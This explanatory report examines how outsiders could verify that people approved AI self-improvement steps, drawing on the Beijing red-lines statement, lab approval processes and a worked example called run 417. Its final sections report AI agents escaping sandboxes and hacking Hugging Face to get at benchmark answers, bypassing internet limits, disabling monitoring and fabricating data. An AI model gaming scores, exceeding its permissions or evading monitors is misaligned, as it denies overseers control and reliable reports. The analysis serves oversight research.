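# Verifying that human approval of AI self-improvement steps actually occurred

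## What does the rule on AI self-improvement require, and what would prove it was kept?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. A proposed limit on this practice would require human approval before an AI system suggests or carries out a change that makes itself or its successor more capable. Scientists from China and the West put this limit into writing in 2024, but they did not describe how anyone outside a company could check that a person had agreed to a change or understood it.

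### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One is that AI systems should not "be able to copy or improve" themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the rule also covers a model that helps train its successor.

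About two dozen people signed the statement, according to the list on *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' website. They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and two people from Chinese companies that train large models: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Nobody on the Beijing list is affiliated with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The statement is not binding. The scientists presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum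 LessWrong. Whether such a model would break the rule that Zhipu's chief executive signed depends on who approves what along the way, which the phrase "fully self-training" does not specify.

In the rule, "explicit" rules out approval by silence, such as a change that takes effect if nobody objects within an hour. "Assistance" requires people to take some part in the work as well as approve it. "Be able to" is the most demanding phrase because it concerns what a system could do. A company whose systems could improve themselves without permission is in breach even if none of them has done so. People who cite the rule tend to leave out these words. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), for example, quotes it at one point without "be able to" and "assistance". Proof of approval therefore covers only part of what the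 signatories asked for, though that part leaves the clearest evidence.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through empirical evaluations or mathematical proofs. Those methods suit claims about how an AI system behaves, but the evidence that a person approved a change consists of records and testimony. The signatories also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, which comes closer to that kind of evidence.

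A year later the meaning of "approval" was still open. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. It says the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear" and does not supply any. It recommends instead that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and that they not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) goes further and calls approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". Hadfield had also signed the Beijing statement. The comprehension standard is demanding at companies where, the paper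 notes, AI already writes three quarters or more of new code.

A substantive approval comes from a person who examined the change, understood it and could have refused. A nominal approval comes from someone who did not examine or understand the change, but it looks identical in a file.

### How an AI system can take part in improving a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of numbers called weights, which developers adjust during a training run, a single continuous job on many chips. Early in training, the model learns to predict text. Later, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, code called the reward scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also improve the data, the training code, and the tools and instructions that surround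 a finished model.

An AI system can take part in nearly all of this. Clymer and colleagues, whose concern is sabotage, describe AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through many actions, such as running programs) that generate training data, write code, run experiments and judge the behaviour of other models. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, joins these activities into a loop, since a company can set a model to work on its successor before releasing either. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

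Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted them partly by who checks the improvement. In some arrangements, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic signal such as a test result decides which changes survive, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Almost all the papers fall into the second arrangement, which fits the Beijing rule poorly. People who review only the finished model approve its release after the improvement has already happened. Company assurances can have the same gap. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still choose its research aims and which findings to pursue, and still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system (Fortune, 2026). A company could honour all of that and still let an agent alter the training method within a project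 people had chosen.

A verifier needs to know what counts as one step. Nobody could approve every small weight adjustment in a training run or every line an agent writes. Bodkin and colleagues use a larger unit, the "contribution", which is a piece of research work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable. It may take one edit or hundreds of agents working at once. Examples include changing the training recipe and adding a new dataset.

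A self-improvement step is a change to an AI model, its training or its tools that an AI system proposed or made with the aim of making that system or its successor more capable. The definition does not require one program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise counts research spread across AI agents, people and automated evaluators as recursive improvement, and it notes that a change to one component need not improve the system's general ability. That is one reason to define the step by its aim. Another is that approval has to come before anyone knows the result, so a definition based on results could not be used to decide which changes need approval. The drawback is that aims are easier to dispute than results. A company could take a change outside the rule by filing it as a bug fix or a cost saving.

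### Run 417 and the four-part claim

An invented case shows what has to be proved. A company is using reinforcement learning to make its model better at programming. Each task comes with ten tests, and the reward is one point if the model's code passes all ten and zero otherwise. An AI agent, which runs on an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy) of the same model, proposes changing the reward to a tenth of a point for every test passed. According to the proposal, the model should learn faster because code that passes only some of the tests will now get some reward. A named researcher approves the change at 14:02. The job, run 417, starts at 14:10 on 4,000 chips and lasts six days, or 4,000 × 24 × 6 = 576,000 chip-hours.

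The proposal is reasonable, but six days of training with the new reward may teach the model to fake answers. The old reward gave nothing to a program that doesn't solve the task but has the expected answers to seven of the tests written into it. The new reward gives that program 0.7. A careful researcher might accept this risk, add a check for faked answers, or refuse. A careless one might never notice the risk, and the entry at 14:02 would look the same as if they had knowingly accepted it.

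For the company to claim truthfully that it kept the approval rule over, say, three months, four things have to hold:

1. The list of self-improvement steps is complete.
2. A named person approved each step.
3. Each approval came before the step.
4. Each approval was substantive.

The log entry for run 417 is fairly good evidence that a named person gave the approval, but it records only that the approval came from someone's account. An agent with the researcher's credentials could also have given it.

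The approval appears to have come first, by eight minutes, as long as nobody altered the recorded times. But this also depends on when the step began. The agent may have tried out the new reward that morning on a few dozen chips to gather evidence for its proposal. If that trial needed approval, the company was late. If it did not, the rule must exempt trials below some size, and an agent could then improve a model through many trials that each stay under the limit. The Beijing signatories did not address this, and no limit is obviously right. Requiring a signature for every trial would slow research badly and would probably lead people to sign many approvals without thinking about them.

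The entry gives almost no evidence of how carefully the researcher reviewed the proposal. It records the minute at which the researcher agreed and nothing about the time before it, so a proposal that arrived at 14:01 produces the same entry as one the researcher studied for two days. A researcher can also review the change thoroughly but sign at 15:00, fifty minutes late, when the job has already used about 3,300 chip-hours.

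No record of run 417 can prove that the list is complete, because other runs may have gone unrecorded. Clymer and colleagues count unauthorized training runs started by a company's own AI agents among the dangers to prepare for.

### Correctness, completeness and the two verifiers

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, distinguishes between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. The same distinction applies to a company's declarations about AI self-improvement. A declaration is correct if it is true, for example, if the named researcher did approve run 417 before it began and understood what they were approving. It is complete if the company declared everything it should have.

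An auditor can test correctness by sampling, but not completeness. Suppose the company declares 400 self-improvement steps for the quarter and 20 of the approvals were nominal. An auditor who picks 40 steps at random, and can reliably recognise a nominal approval, has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, though recognising them is the hard part. Even examining all 400 steps would not reveal one that the company left out. Evidence of omissions has to come from somewhere other than the list, such as records of what the chips were doing.

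How much of this can be checked depends on who is checking. A regulator with legal access can demand the log, compare it with other records, question the researcher and punish false answers. A foreign state has few of these powers. It sees what the company or the company's government chooses to hand over, plus whatever is visible from outside. Chen and colleagues point out that even researchers can observe the most advanced industrial practice only through what the laboratories publish. Both the regulator and the foreign state have to consider that the company may be hiding something, but the foreign state also has to consider that the company's government may be helping to hide it.

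Verification by a foreign state may soon matter in practice. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and gives little further detail. If an approval rule ever became one of those guardrails, the United States and China would each need to verify that laboratories in the other country had kept it.

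Some AI researchers doubt that red lines on AI self-improvement can work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they split over whether red lines were a good response. One participant objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A researcher at a leading company expected it to be "a nightmare to get people to verify that they are adhering to these rules". Others worried that a line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to help. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed limits.

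The interviewees were 25 volunteers out of 182 people invited, not a random sample. The interviewers raised the Beijing wording only in an optional question, so the doubts concern red lines in general more than approval. The objection about definition applies to all red lines, but it is weaker against an approval rule than against a capability threshold, because nobody has to decide how capable is too capable. Somebody still has to decide which changes need a signature, and the morning trial before run 417 shows how much discretion that leaves. The objection about verification is as strong against an approval rule as against a capability threshold.

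## Where do laboratories ask for human approval now?

A change like the new reward in run 417 passes several points where a person can approve or reject it before it becomes part of a working model. A coding agent asks for permission to act, and a colleague reviews the code. Someone agrees to allocate chips to a training run. Later, senior people decide whether staff may use the resulting model, and whether customers may. The early approvals cover single commands and edits, and the late ones cover whole models. None of them covers exactly the kind of change that the Beijing rule concerns, which falls between the two.

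### The permission prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. By default, it shows the developer the proposed action and waits for approval before editing a file or running a command with lasting effects. The developer can allow the action once, allow that kind of action from then on, or refuse. In run 417, the first request might be to change one line in the file that computes the reward. The session transcript then contains the request and the developer's answer.

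Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since an agent that proposes only sensible actions should usually get approval. But it does make each approval weak evidence of care. Suppose a careful user refuses 7 requests in 100 and a careless one never refuses. The careless user is then only about 1.08 times as likely to approve any given request, so a single approval barely helps an auditor tell them apart. A longer streak is stronger evidence of carelessness, because a careful user would approve 50 requests in a row less than 3 per cent of the time.

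Many users switch the approval prompts off. In a study of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of approving each action. That may well be a better use of their attention, but it leaves an auditor with no recorded approval, only the absence of an objection, which is not the explicit approval that the Beijing rule asks for. These figures describe Claude Code's users in general, so they are only a rough guide to how people who train frontier models behave.

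Anthropic has since added an "auto mode", in which a separate AI model judges each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, includes such automation in his "Steps of AI Adoption", a five-step scale of how much a team relies on AI. *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?*, a personal blog post by Rentier Digital, paraphrases the third step as auto mode handling routine merges (additions to a team's shared code) while people step in for exceptions. A person who manages by exception has approved a way of sorting changes and sees only the changes that it sends to them.

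Anthropic runs too many agents for people to answer every approval prompt. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports in some detail. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. A second automatic system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

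According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see perhaps one in every one to two million by this route. Researchers also look at their own agents' output, which the 50 cases do not include. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, whether sudden or gradual, so they might not flag a reward change like run 417's, which an agent proposed in good faith.

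### Code review and the launch of a run

Before a change enters the shared code, a second person usually has to review it. The software that stores the code records who proposed the change, who approved it and when, and the exact lines changed. Of the everyday approvals, this one leaves the best record, because it ties a named account to specific text. Like the entry for run 417, it does not show how long the reviewer spent. The reviewer's comments are only weak evidence of that, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to object to.

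The growth of AI-written code also strains review more than any other step. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Alphabet says AI generates half of new code at Google. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, a case of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that do not speed up limit the speed of the whole.

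Suppose writing a change takes 80 per cent of the working time and reviewing it takes 20 per cent. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the total time falls from 1 to 0.8/8 + 0.2 = 0.3. The work then goes about 3.3 times faster, and review takes two thirds of the time. To go even faster, a company has to shorten review, hand some of it to AI, or find more reviewers. If it ships eight times the code with the same reviewing hours, each line gets an eighth of the review time on average. Lines of code are a crude measure, and some of the extra code may need little checking, but reviewers are still under pressure to give only nominal approval.

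After the new reward is merged, someone still has to launch run 417 with it switched on, and a large run may need separate approval. That approval can easily be a decision about resources, such as whether the team may use 4,000 chips for six days. A manager could sensibly approve that without knowing that the reward had changed. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, will have recorded the account, the start time and the number of chips. The reasons for the launch, if anyone wrote them down, are more likely to be in a chat thread or a planning document. A job that fits within a team's usual share of chips may need no separate approval, and the agent's morning trial of the new reward could have been such a job.

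### Internal use and release

The companies' published safety frameworks cover decisions about whole models. The three largest Western laboratories each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) compares them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold at two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, happening in one year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that help as much, compared with 2024, as giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

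The frameworks differ in who decides. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly judged whether safeguards were good enough to go ahead, and they informed the board. Version 3, in force since February 2026, relies on Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision, which a board committee can review. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a corporate governance body to find a safety case adequate before the release of a model that has reached a critical level. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a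 system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the threshold for machine-learning research.

These decisions leave much fuller records than a permission prompt does, with named officers, written grounds and sometimes a published report. But they don't satisfy the approval rule, because the frameworks use them to judge whether a model has become dangerous enough to need more protection, not to approve individual changes. Changes that gradually bring a model to a threshold need no decision at this level if each is too small to cross it. Once a model crosses the threshold, the frameworks call for better security or safeguards but don't call for a signature on each later change.

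The published reports also have gaps. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

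A company has to judge whether it has reached its own threshold, and outsiders may disagree. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Three months later METR published its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold.

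The two estimates do not directly contradict each other, because Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared one period with another. The policy uses a third baseline, the average pace from 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster than that average by 2025, doubling the 2025 pace would comfortably exceed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promising a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy.

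### What "Claude leads" means for approval

Anthropic reported in a September post that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is based on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where an AI system finds a problem, works out and tests a solution, and deploys it with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none at AL5.

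So a person is still present in the work that Claude leads, but the definition doesn't specify what that person approves. Suppose the researcher in run 417 had typed "make the model better at programming" and the agent had come up with the new reward, tested it and prepared the job. The researcher would have chosen the goal, but whether they also approved the change would depend on what happened next. The work could count as AL4 whether they studied the reward closely or glanced at a summary, and whether they did so before or after the run. Using the 26 per cent as evidence about the approval rule would also require knowing the share of those tasks in which a person approved the specific change before it took effect.

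The measurement is also imprecise. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and documents, and Business Today notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Still, measurement error is unlikely to explain all of a rise this steep, from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

### Two measures that ask about approval directly

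Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how well people oversee it. Two of the measures relate closely to who approved what. The paper defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, which is nearly the same as substantive approval.

Their seventh measure is a survey about AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing chips between teams, or deploying a model. For each decision, researchers would tick what the AI did: generated the options that people chose from, analysed the data, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant modification. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe the oversight it received. Chan and colleagues suggest building the questions into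 existing approval procedures, such as the sign-off for a training run, so that the answers are recorded when the decision is made. For run 417, the researcher would have to tick the box for a recommendation adopted without significant modification, which the entry at 14:02 does not show. Because the answers are self-reported, researchers may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations, and companies may do the same to look careful.

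The fourteenth measure is a permission list, which states what actions AI systems may take and what human review, if any, each one needs. It would cover actions such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model and opening sensitive data. The company would record the default for each action and any notable departures from it. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately to highly feasible because a company that uses agents has to set these permissions anyway and only needs to write them down.

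A dated list would show whether the morning trial broke a company rule. If agents were allowed to start jobs below, say, 100 chips without asking, it did not, and the remaining question is whether that limit was sensible. An auditor could also look for jobs just under the limit. But the list would not show how the policy is applied. As Chan and colleagues point out, managers may grant exceptions freely, and the human approval may be "perfunctory". Nor would the list settle whether a standing permission counts as approval of each step. Such a permission is an explicit human decision, but it covers a whole class of future changes that nobody could have examined when it was granted. If it counted as approval of each step, a company could comply with the Beijing rule by signing once a year.

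Chan and colleagues consider answers about high-stakes decisions highly sensitive and suggest that governments collect them in confidence. They also concede that outsiders may find it hard to verify measures companies collect about themselves.

The table lists the approval points in the order a change like run 417's would reach them. The entries for internal use and release are based on the framework versions described above.

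| Step | Who approves | Record left | Record missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | The developer, or an automatic monitor | Session transcript, with any prompt and answer | Whether the developer read the request; any human yes where approval is automatic |
| Code review | A colleague, perhaps with AI help | Exact lines changed, reviewer's account, time, comments | Time spent; what the reviewer understood |
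| Launch of a large run | A research lead or whoever controls the chips | Scheduler entry with account, start time and chips | Grounds for the launch; whether the approver knew what had changed |
| Internal use | Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI: leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; Google DeepMind: a governance body, for models past the research threshold | Risk Report, capability and safeguard reports, or safety case | Approval of the separate changes that produced the model; decisions on models below the thresholds |
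| Release | The same people | The same documents, often with a published system card describing the model's tests | Any link from the released model back to each AI-proposed change |

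## How have lapses in internal approval come to light?

Outsiders know of several cases in which an AI company's internal approvals failed. In some, a person went ahead without an approval the company required, or got one over the objections of staff. In others, AI agents did something other than what people had approved, which was usually a test. The cases below concern related approvals, for releasing a model, editing its instructions or running it in a test, rather than approval of a self-improvement step. How they came to light still matters, because a regulator checking the Beijing rule would depend on the same kinds of people and records.

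### People who went ahead without approval

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the two companies defined capability thresholds that trigger a review, and that GPT-4 went through one.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India, and some of them complained about the chatbot's behaviour that November. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, almost nobody elsewhere noticed until the public launch of Bing Chat in February 2023 produced similar stories. Semafor reported at the time that Microsoft had not initially disclosed the Indian test.

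Readers could tell from the complaints that a test had taken place, but not which model was answering or whether the safety board had agreed to the test. That information came from insiders. OpenAI's directors heard of the missing review in December 2022, when an employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The public heard in June 2024, about 19 months after the complaints. In an article carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said colleagues had told him that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. He added that the safety board did nothing to stop the wider release once it found out.

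Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this and said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Shaw may have been misinformed, but the reversal shows that a company's denial is weak evidence when outsiders cannot request the records behind it.

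An approval file did settle another dispute from the same winter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and learned that the safety board had approved only one. One of the unapproved features let users fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own purposes. This is the only case here in which the approval record itself settled the matter, and it did so because someone entitled to see the record asked for it.

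Memos that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to fellow directors describe a 2023 episode in which Sam Altman apparently told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety approval. Altman had cited the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon, but when Murati asked Kwon on Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative has since called the matter "not a big deal". It may not have been, but exemptions are awkward for auditors because they leave no entry in a log of approvals. The evidence against this one came from a Slack exchange that Murati could easily not have started.

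Users exposed a skipped approval much faster at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. The next day xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the instructions the chatbot receives before it answers. People noticed within hours because the replies were public and odd, but they might never have noticed a subtler edit. xAI did not name the person responsible, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account of how its review had failed.

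Executives can also approve something after staff have warned them against it. Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, which saw some of the messages, reported that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. They spoke without authorization, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is disinterested. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, which supports the employees'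 account.

The executives may not have broken any company rule. The emails are still better evidence than most approval logs, because they record what the approvers had heard before deciding. The entry for run 417 would be far more informative if the file also held a colleague's warning about faked answers and the researcher's reply.

### Agents that went beyond what people had approved

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

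Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believe the agents were after the benchmark's reference solutions. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents pursued the score instead of the assigned task, and the new reward in run 417 encourages the same fault.

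The approval for this evaluation covered agents working inside a sealed environment. A log could correctly record who gave that approval, and that it came well before the start, and still describe a different event from the one that took place.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, a week after the first recorded action, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agent was responsible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks beforehand.

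The first public evidence of the attack came from the victim, which had kept detailed logs and was willing to publish its findings. If it had kept poor logs or stayed quiet, the attack would have remained hidden for longer. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

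OpenAI's own monitoring caught the next serious case, during a training run. On 20 September, only weeks after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent got around the controls on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported the company's account in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. California alleges, according to International Business Times UK, that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

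Run 417 used 4,000 chips, so two more hours of training would amount to 8,000 chip-hours. If the state's account is right, the run continued during that time only because nobody had yet stopped it. This is close to approval by silence, which the Beijing rule excludes. A company could prevent this by making such an alert halt the run until a named person restarts it, which would also create a record of the restart.

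OpenAI also searched earlier activity and found other instances of unauthorized internet access that it had missed, The New York Times reported. It paused training of its most advanced models. Such a search is possible only if a company keeps old records. A regulator could easily require companies to search their past logs whenever someone finds a new type of lapse.

Anthropic found lapses of its own that summer. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the company's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement and more than three months after the earliest of the evaluations, in April. The case falls between the two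 kinds of lapse, because someone approved a test, someone presumably set it up wrongly by mistake, and the models acted on that setup. Meta and Google have reported similar escapes.

The value of these self-reports depends on whether the monitoring works, and agents have interfered with monitoring too. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California also alleges that swarms of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Administrators can often edit or delete records, so an auditor would need to find out which logs those agents could access, including any log of approvals.

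Some of the lapses OpenAI has disclosed would undermine an approval without any break-in. Mother Jones reported that on 16 September OpenAI described six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior", in which models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. The made-up data may matter most for an approval rule. In run 417, the researcher relies on the results of the agent's morning trial. If the agent had invented them, the researcher could study the proposal for two days, understand every line, and still approve a change that had never been shown to work. Substantive approval therefore needs evidence that the approver can check without relying on the agent that made the proposal.

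### California's allegations and OpenAI's reply

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring. The state wants a court order changing how the company works and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every proven violation. No court has tested these claims, which the state makes "on information and belief", a standard phrase for allegations that a plaintiff has not yet proved.

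The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time of the suit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to International Business Times UK, so the public knew of at most about a third of them. The total depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control, and it does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. A company that uses a broad definition will look worse than one that barely keeps count.

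The state says it got the total but not the details behind it. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If so, even a regulator with legal powers may be unable to check the total it receives.

OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. Pusateri told Boone that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that do not match its instructions or goals. He pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying such behaviour. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that the company would keep working constructively with the attorney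 general. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he did not address the figure of 80.

His point about the other laboratories is fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported escapes. But it does not address the narrower complaint that OpenAI had told the public about 27 incidents while knowing of more than 80. A company can publish long reports on some incidents and still not disclose others.

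### Who noticed, and what the sample leaves out

The table lists the person or system that first noticed each lapse separately from how outsiders learned of it. The delay is the time from the lapse until outsiders knew.

| Lapse | Who noticed first | How outsiders learned | Delay | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | OpenAI staff | Former employee, through the press | About 19 months | Microsoft's admission |
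| GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | A director who asked for the documents | Press | More than two years | The safety board's records |
| Claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | A colleague who checked the claim | Press, from internal memos | More than a year | A Slack message |
| Change to Grok's prompt, 2025 | Users, from visible behaviour | Users, then xAI's own statement | About a day | xAI's statement |
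| Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | Staff | Staff, through the press | Months | Emails, and OpenAI's later admission |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | The victim | The victim | About a week | The victim's logs, then reports by OpenAI and METR |
| Misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic, 2026 | The company | Self-report | More than three months for the earliest | Anthropic's disclosure |
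| Escape during a training run, September 2026 | The company's monitoring | Self-report | Within a week | OpenAI's report |

Insiders were the first to notice four of the eight lapses. The companies themselves found two, a victim found one, and users found one. The press discovered none, but outsiders learned of all four that insiders had noticed from press reports. Those four took longest to come out, except perhaps the warnings about monitoring. An insider who knows of a lapse has to decide to speak, find someone who will listen, and risk their job, whereas Hugging Face only had to publish its findings.

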